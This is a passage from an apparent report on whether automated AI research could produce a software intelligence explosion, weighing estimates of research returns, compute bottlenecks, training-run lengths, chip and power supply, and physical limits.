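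They then made three adjustments. Better prompts, fine-tuning and harnesses multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Better software also gives AI new abilities, besides reducing the computing power needed for old ones, and that could plausibly double r again. These two changes brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the past progress came while computing power was growing and might have been slower on a fixed stock of chips.

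The final range includes the threshold of 1, and the adjustments that produced it are larger than the gap between most estimates and 1. These adjustments are informed guesses, so the case for acceleration depends at least as much on judgement as on the measurements.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model considers only the number of researchers, not their ability. That model implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure behind OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper instead estimates returns separately for capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).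 Both central estimates favour acceleration, but the efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold, and both intervals include values below it.

### Why r is so hard to measure

An estimate of r needs a measure of progress and a measure of effort, and both are poor.

The usual measure of progress in language models is how much algorithmic efficiency in training rises each year. A common estimate is a factor of 3. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI lists four studies with central estimates between 3 and 16 and error bars from 1.1 to 300. The essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

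Moving from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 10 roughly doubles r if the estimate of effort stays the same, because a factor of 3 is 1.6 doublings and a factor of 10 is 3.3. An r of 0.7 would become 1.5.

The estimates vary so much partly because there are few models to compare. One method picks a level of ability and looks for later models that reach it with less compute, but a single pair of models can give an implausible result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of over 200 million a year. Another method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. One such study assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. None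 of the studies fully covers reinforcement learning and the other training that follows pretraining, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes.

It is also unclear what the figures measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved by a factor of 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet their designs are fairly similar. The essay suggests that much of the difference comes from better training data. Developers trained early language models on barely filtered web pages, but they now select, rewrite and generate text to teach the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

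Distillation shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of the ability of the larger model it learned from, and its training took 3 percent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability, but it does not help a developer reach a level that no model has reached before. If much of the measured progress comes from gains like this, the measurements overstate how fast research is improving the most advanced systems.

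Other improvements in data could help AI improve itself. AI can already filter text and write practice tasks, and the essay raises the possibility that better practice tasks alone could sustain a software intelligence explosion. Some of the remaining gain probably comes from algorithms that help more as training runs get larger, and a fixed supply of chips would limit that part. On balance, the essay's author came to think such an explosion was less likely, though still possible.

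Research effort is at least as hard to count. Erdil and colleagues describe several ways to get it wrong:

- The number of authors leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments, which may have caused some of the progress.
- Ideas spread between fields, so a count of people working on one subject misses useful work in others. A count that includes everyone brings in a lot of irrelevant work.
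- A narrow count grows faster than a broad one when a field is young, and that lowers the estimate of r.
- People may move into a field because it looks promising. Effort and progress would then rise together even if the extra people contributed little.

Even the chess data have this problem, because the number of daily tests depends partly on how much computing power developers have. λ for Stockfish may therefore measure the benefit of running more experiments better than it measures the benefit of having more people with ideas. Another way to calibrate the loop is to measure how much AI already helps researchers.

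### How many researchers can work at once?

Another weakness of the Jones law, which better data would not fix, is that it allows for duplicated work but puts no limit on the pace of progress. Even if λ is as low as 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast. This hardly matters when the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, as it did in the data behind the estimates, but it matters much more if automation multiplies that number by a thousand or a million.

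Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is always a limit to how fast improvements can be made, however many people work on them at once, and that this limit depends on the tools of the time. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at once, so better tools can raise the limit.

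One limit on AI research is that some steps, such as those in a training run, have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but they cannot shorten each run indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* rules out infinite growth when rounds of improvement have a minimum length of this kind.

The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Ning and colleagues' agents found far fewer improvements when they could not see records of earlier experiments, which suggests that even a small team depends heavily on shared results. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

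AI teams do have some advantages over human ones. New copies need no training before they join a project, and they can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully. After that, the ceiling would rise only as fast as the technology for dividing and coordinating work improves, and there are three possibilities:

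- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it makes no difference and the usual threshold applies.
- If it rises more slowly, but still fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates less sharply.
- If it rises only just fast enough to offset that difficulty, automation can make growth faster but cannot keep it accelerating.

In the earlier example, with β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, ten doublings of efficiency multiply the number of AI researchers by 1,024 and double the pace of progress. If progress is instead limited from the start by how many researchers can usefully work together, that number would have to rise more than 320-fold over the same ten doublings for progress to accelerate at all. A 512-fold rise would increase the pace by only about 32 percent.

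On this view, historical estimates of r can still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, if they show that AI algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the answer also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has studied. This argument applies to gains from having more researchers. An AI could also speed up research without a larger team, by getting better at judging which ideas to try.

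Researchers could measure some of this directly. Epoch AI's essay suggests repeating comparisons of old and new algorithms at larger scales, and observing how much progress researchers make when their computing power is limited. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Starting every group from the same code would help distinguish the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas becoming harder to find. The test would show roughly how many agents can work on the problem before new ones mostly duplicate others' work. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how far that number can rise.

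## Does a fixed supply of computing power cap the speed?

Even a million perfectly coordinated AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. With a fixed supply, they could use each chip more efficiently for a while, but once they had removed the waste, adding researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips. Progress would then slow down, because each further improvement takes more experiments to find.

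In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls limited computing power the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better AI software on a fixed stock of chips. He doesn't think the objection succeeds.

### How developers divide their compute

AI companies already use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs, basic research, generating training data and unreleased models.

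The estimate is rough because it combines press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last quarter, with guesses about individual models. For GPT-4.5, for example, the guess is that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the stock market.

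| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

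More recent figures are less detailed. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for R&D and the rest to serve users.

AI systems that do research now use the same limited supply of compute as experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the current share, but the starting share must have been 1 percent or less, since the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

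### A formula for the bottleneck

Companies evidently value experiments, but their budgets alone do not tell us what would happen if research labour became abundant. Economists usually approach such questions with the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour by people or AIs. Each is a multiple of its level today, so all three start at 1. The weight a measures how much compute matters at the start, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements and the pace has a maximum. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which has no maximum, though extra labour still brings a less than proportional gain. If ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes.

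Suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2, and labour rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. Since 100^(−0.2) is about 0.4, the bracket comes to 0.7, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace about 6 times today's. As labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's, which is the most this model allows however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are.

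| Increase in labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No maximum | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of US manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum pace at about 2 to 100 times today's.

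The maximum also depends heavily on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research increases when the company uses 1 percent more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the rest, its weight is about two thirds, and the maximum falls from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4.

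Even a capped pace could be very fast at first. Suppose efficiency now triples every year, β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) is 0.5, and automation immediately raises the pace to the 32-fold maximum. Efficiency would then improve 1,024-fold in about 21 months, compared with more than six years at today's pace. By that point, ideas would be so much harder to find that the pace would have fallen back to today's level. If the maximum were 5.7-fold instead, the pace would return to today's level after a 32-fold improvement, which would take about 18 months.

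### What four companies' spending shows

Because a washing-machine factory is a poor guide to AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace compute. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

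The method estimates σ from changes in prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more of it per researcher, and σ measures how strongly the company responds. If the relative price of compute falls by 10 percent and compute per researcher rises by about the same proportion, σ is about 1 and the split of the budget between the two hardly changes. If compute per researcher rises by more than that, compute takes up a growing share of the budget and σ is above 1.

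With 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour are good substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data.

They then tried a version in which the important input is the number of experiments near the scale of each company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive over time, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as expected if they could not do without such experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

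The two versions therefore disagree because they explain the same rise in compute spending differently. Companies are either buying more compute because it has become cheap or paying more for it because they need it.

The difference matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of research compute:

- If σ is above 1, the usual threshold applies, and r (the returns to research) has to be above 1.
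- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. With a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between these cases. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The report put OpenAI's "training" spending at $3 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that its final runs cost about $500 million, so the training category also seems to include a lot of experimentation.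 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Whitfill and Wu later revised the first estimate in a forum discussion, after a reader pointed out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the effective price of compute had fallen faster than the data showed. When they assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. With equal weights, that implies a maximum of about 270 times today's pace for a fixed number of experiments, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 times to no maximum. The correction does not affect the second version, because better algorithms reduce the cost of experiments and of the largest training runs in the same proportion.

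### Can AI researchers get more from each chip?

The reader's point is also one of Davidson's main replies to the objection. Progress needs experiments, and compute matters only because experiments use it. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, research input doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the threshold is again an r of 1. However, experiments mostly involve training, while AI researchers need inference, and the efficiency of the two might not improve at the same rate. If it doesn't, and the inputs are complements, the one that improves more slowly will hold back progress.

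A sceptic can respond that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips could stop enlarging its best model and use better algorithms to reach the same ability with smaller and smaller runs. Its experiments would then need less computing power for a while, but the company might learn less from them about how to train a more capable model.

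Davidson doubts that experiments need to be so large. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that leading companies have also greatly enlarged their "small" experiments, which may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The historical record suggests that an experiment can be much smaller than the final run, but it is unclear from that record whether progress would continue if experiments stopped growing.

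Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ideas, designing tests that reveal more, and stopping failing runs early. The studies of manufacturing measured the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the effect is plausible.

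Avoiding failed experiments can save only a limited amount of compute. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of the 700 edits it tried, so a researcher with perfect foresight could have made the same gains with a thirty-fifth of the compute. To do better than that, an AI would also need to come up with better ideas.

Another reply is that the formula may not extend to automated AI research. According to Davidson, economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply AI research labour by thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, possibly because companies eventually reorganise production around whatever has become abundant. AI researchers might be able to reorganise their work in days or weeks.

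Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested the formula against the history of AI. He estimated that since 2012 the compute available for experiments has grown about 100-million-fold, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ were −0.4 and the inputs were in balance today, the formula would imply that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 1 percent, which is hard to believe. Davidson agreed that this is a strong argument against the version of the formula that uses raw compute as an input. The argument is much weaker if the formula instead counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less.

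Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's compute whose staff think ten times as slowly as people and are no better than OpenAI's median researcher. It would surely make much slower progress, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster and better researchers stopped exactly at the level of today's staff. A defender of the bottleneck can reply that today's researchers constantly ask for more compute, whereas the slow ones could not use all they had, which is evidence that compute is scarce now. But companies also pay very high salaries for the best researchers, which suggests that labour is scarce too.

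Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum pace is below 10 times today's, and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that with ρ in this range, the bottleneck would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too optimistic, since after a 1,000-fold increase in labour the pace is already three times as high with a ρ of 0 as with −0.2. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could at some point achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

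### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Much of this dispute depends on whether small experiments can reveal the most valuable improvements. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions by removing them from a small model.

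Most of the inventions each reduced the compute needed by less than half, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the inventions together achieved only 7.9. Including estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and a more efficient model design still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

The researchers then compared two designs across a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which most language models now use, can look back at every earlier token directly. Its advantage grew as the models improved, from 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute these gains to each change:

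| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements included in the total | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale and together account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in doublings. For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold.

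The extrapolation is long because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, and their study stops in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

If the pattern holds, a fixed stock of chips would reduce the benefit of new algorithms and make the best ones harder to recognise. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important as models grew.

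Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the formula C = T × min(A, T), C is the AI's ability, A is the quality of its algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000 or even a million, changes nothing, because there is too little compute to take advantage of the better algorithms. Ability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips. If T then doubles to 200, ability quadruples to 40,000. Under the more usual assumption that C = A × T, ability would keep rising with A.

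But past improvements may have needed scale because researchers were looking for improvements that work at scale. A company that expects to have far more compute in two years has good reason to develop methods suited to that compute, and little reason to perfect small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself on fixed compute, research might turn towards algorithms that make better use of small runs.

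The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support, because contestants made training 31 times faster in under two years with a small model on fixed hardware. That is a larger gain than Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale from a decade of inventions. The comparison is loose, because the contest measures time, which also falls when programmers use the chips better, while Gundlach and colleagues count operations. Contestants could also eventually run out of existing research to use.

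DeepSeek is a larger example of a developer adapting to scarce compute. Export controls restricted its access to the best chips, and it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. However, Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at large scale, and millions of chip-hours is still a lot of compute. A shortage of chips can evidently push researchers towards more efficient methods. But every leading developer so far has had a growing supply of compute, so nobody knows how long these efficiency gains would continue if the supply stopped growing.

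## How long do training runs, chip supply and physical tests take?

Even when chips are plentiful, a leading model takes months to train. Epoch AI lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020.

The largest language-model training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but they probably won't get much longer. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer planning a very long run would do better to wait for better ones and train for less time. Epoch AI estimates that this limits useful runs to about 9 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months.

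### Why a run cannot be shortened at will

Training is a long series of weight updates, each starting from the weights the last one produced. With more chips, a developer can process more text in each update and so make fewer updates. Past a certain amount of text per update, known as the critical batch size, adding more barely reduces the number of updates needed.

The chips also have to exchange data constantly. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) calculates that, with H100 chips and current methods, this traffic leaves chips increasingly idle in runs above 10^28 operations, and that communication delays rule out runs above 10^31. The largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a twentieth of the lower limit. Much larger batches, or far faster networks with a tenth of the delay, could raise both limits at least a few hundredfold. The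 same traffic makes it harder to shorten a run of fixed size by adding chips.

Still, training for three months is partly a choice. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. One such run would take little more than a day if it could use the whole site efficiently. Developers have mostly used their extra chips to train larger models rather than to shorten runs.

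Eth and Davidson of Forethought expect developers to prefer shorter runs if progress becomes very fast, because a model that took months to train would soon be out of date. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

### How much retraining would slow the loop

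Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade would delay faster progress. It assumes, as a rough starting point, that once AI does all AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, which uses up one more doubling. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, a delay of about 20 percent. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the developer would need two.

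This calculation assumes that runs get shorter gradually as progress speeds up. If automation came suddenly, while runs were still long, retraining would add much more time. The table shows how many months the simple model in the same research note takes to reach infinite progress, a stand-in for the point where some real limit would take over. At the start, software doubles every two to six weeks, depending on the row.

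| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or AI improves a great deal without retraining. Its comparison of scenarios with and without retraining probably overstates how much waiting for training runs slows progress. The scenario with retraining uses only half of the compute for research, while the other uses all of it, so some of the slowdown comes from doing less research.

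The 20 percent estimate has the opposite weakness, because it lets runs shrink indefinitely, which the chain of updates may not allow.

Some improvements don't have to wait for a new pretraining run. A developer can give an existing model better prompts and tools, fine-tune it briefly, or make it cheaper to run. Reinforcement learning can also improve a pretrained model a good deal, as it did for Xiaomi's. Nobody has shown how much these updates can improve a model before it needs a new pretraining run.

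### How fast the supply of chips grows

In practice, the stock of chips keeps growing. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had doubled every 7 months since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 8. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported slower growth in October, with the capacity sold each quarter doubling every 9 months since 2024, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

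These figures count chips sold, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several more months before they are in use. The capacity to run AI agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The number of AI researchers that the world's chips can run may therefore grow faster than the capacity to test their ideas.

AI could speed up this growth through two feedback loops, which Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats separately. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. Both kinds of growth already happen with people in charge. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google rose 65 percent and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average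 chip was about 20 percent more powerful.

Both loops are slower than the software loop:

- **Chip technology:** Computing power per dollar improves by about 35 percent a year, which is a doubling every 2.3 years. AI could shorten the design work, but making a new chip still takes months, engineers then have to test it, and a successor to today's best chip-printing technology may take decades.
- **Chip production:** A new chip factory takes years to build and equip. Factories also depend on many suppliers, and any of them can hold up the rest. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. An AI that designed a better processor would not have relieved that shortage.

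### Power, money and sites

Chips also need buildings and electricity. The largest known AI data centre in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the site's power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts and its cost at $35 billion. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. AI worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power used by New York State.

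Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of the largest pretraining runs partly to the time it takes even the richest companies to build data centres. Local opposition can delay a site further, however much the developer is willing to pay.

Money may become the tighter limit. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI says that building computing capacity faster than now would require dramatic economic changes. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, making them more dependent on borrowing or savings.

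Even the present growth rate is hard to sustain. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while computing power per dollar improves by 35 percent, spending has to rise by about 85 percent a year. At that rate, annual spending of $1 trillion would grow to nearly $12 trillion in four years, or about a tenth of current world output. Growth in chip supply therefore has to slow within a few years unless AI makes chips much cheaper or the economy much larger.

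### Physical experiments

Many fields besides chip-making depend on physical tests. A new drug, for example, must be tested in cells, animals and people, and a trial has to follow patients for five years to find out whether the drug keeps them alive that long.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who is behind the growth law) models how much AI could speed up such fields. He divides research into tasks that are complements. In his main example, overall progress is the harmonic mean of the results on each task, an average that depends mostly on the smallest values. This fits an earlier study he co-wrote, which estimated how strongly tasks hold each other back in hundreds of fields, though that study compared people, not machines.

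Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks while the rest stay as they are. With a fixed budget, the model then reduces to a simple rule:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share of today's spending that goes to the slow tasks)²

About two thirds of research spending goes to researchers' pay, and the rest goes to equipment, buildings and materials. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks and makes all the equipment infinitely productive, the tasks people still do account for half of today's spending, and the field moves 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90 percent of the human tasks instead, the field moves 225 times as fast.

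Jones notes that such figures are even harder to reach if telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment don't improve along with AI. The last column applies the same rule to a field where none of this equipment improves.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Speedup if equipment also becomes infinitely productive | Speedup if equipment stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.3 |
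| 90% | 225 | 6.3 |
| 100% | No limit | 9 |

The formula squares the share because the field gains in two ways. The automated tasks stop holding up the others, and the money once spent on them can fund more work on the slow ones. But money can't shorten a five-year trial. If tests take up half of a project's time and nobody can speed them up, the project can go at most twice as fast. Running more trials at once would bring more results each year, but each result would take just as long.

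Jones therefore expects the effects of superintelligent AI to vary widely by field. It could enormously speed up progress in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, but the gain might be modest in drug development or particle physics. AI research is closer to software design, except that large training runs slow it down much as clinical trials slow drug development.

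One piece of his evidence for strong bottlenecks is that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. This shows that speeding up one task does not speed up the whole field by as much. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can do most of the tasks, and the model allows very large gains in that case.

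### When reasoning can replace a test

A better researcher may need fewer tests. Cunningham writes in a draft essay, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, that how many fewer depends on the problem. The essay compares research to exploring a landscape where the height of each spot is unknown until someone visits it.

In a random landscape, knowing the height at one place doesn't help predict the height anywhere else. Intelligence then helps only with remembering which places people have already tried. Cunningham's examples include discovering new species and mapping the exact sequence of a genome. In a rugged landscape, researchers can use each result to learn about nearby places but not distant ones, and fairly simple methods can already make the best use of it. A regular landscape has a deeper pattern, and someone who understands it can predict heights far from any place people have visited.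 Protein folding is an example. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, so laboratories often don't have to measure it.

However, AlphaFold learned the pattern from many shapes that laboratories had already measured. Its predictions also cover only one step in developing a drug. Jones points out that this success has not sped up drug design much overall, because a drug that fits its target may still be toxic or do nothing for patients.

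The type of landscape can also depend on how much researchers know. Cunningham puts plant breeding among the random cases, but only if breeders just select the best plants from the last crop. A breeder who can predict yield from a plant's genes doesn't have to grow every candidate. AI could replace more tests as it learns more, though it would need some tests to find the pattern and more to check that it holds.

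Some results in AI research follow regular patterns, so small trials can predict them. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which saved a great deal of testing. But small trials can also mislead, as they did with multi-query attention.

### How far the physical limits are

Each route to more capable AI has a limit, even without delays. Forethought estimates these limits in factors of ten of effective compute, which is the amount of computing power that would give the same result with today's software and chips.

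| Route | Room for improvement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 (9 to 15) | Comparison with how efficiently people learn |
| Chip technology | About 2 with current designs, 6 in total | Least energy that ordinary computing can use |
| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, 14 with all of the Sun's energy | Energy available to run the chips |

The total is about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and sets aside regulation and other human constraints.

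The software estimate is the least certain. It assumes that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime and that a future AI will need 10^29 to learn as much, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. The note adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because an AI could study better material for longer than people do and might use better algorithms than the brain. This addition is mostly judgement, and nobody knows whether one operation in a brain is equivalent to one in a computer.

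The estimate also depends on the starting point. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations could already match a person, the same reasoning would leave room for 7 to 13 orders of magnitude of improvement. Even the low end is a ten-million-fold improvement, which would take about 15 years if efficiency tripled every year, or two years if it doubled every month.

The estimate for chips relies on Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At about ten erasures per operation, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. The physics is well established, but nobody knows how to build a practical chip that comes close to the limit. Forethought expects only a 200-fold gain from the current kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

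The production estimate multiplies a 100-fold increase in AI's share of the world's electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in the energy people capture, mostly from sunlight. The 100-fold figure is out of date because it assumes that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. AI now uses tens of gigawatts, which is closer to 1 percent, so its share could grow only 10- to 30-fold before reaching the estimate's limit of 10 to 30 percent. Nearly all of the remaining growth depends on covering much of the Earth with solar panels, which would take a vast amount of construction even if robots did the work.

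## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

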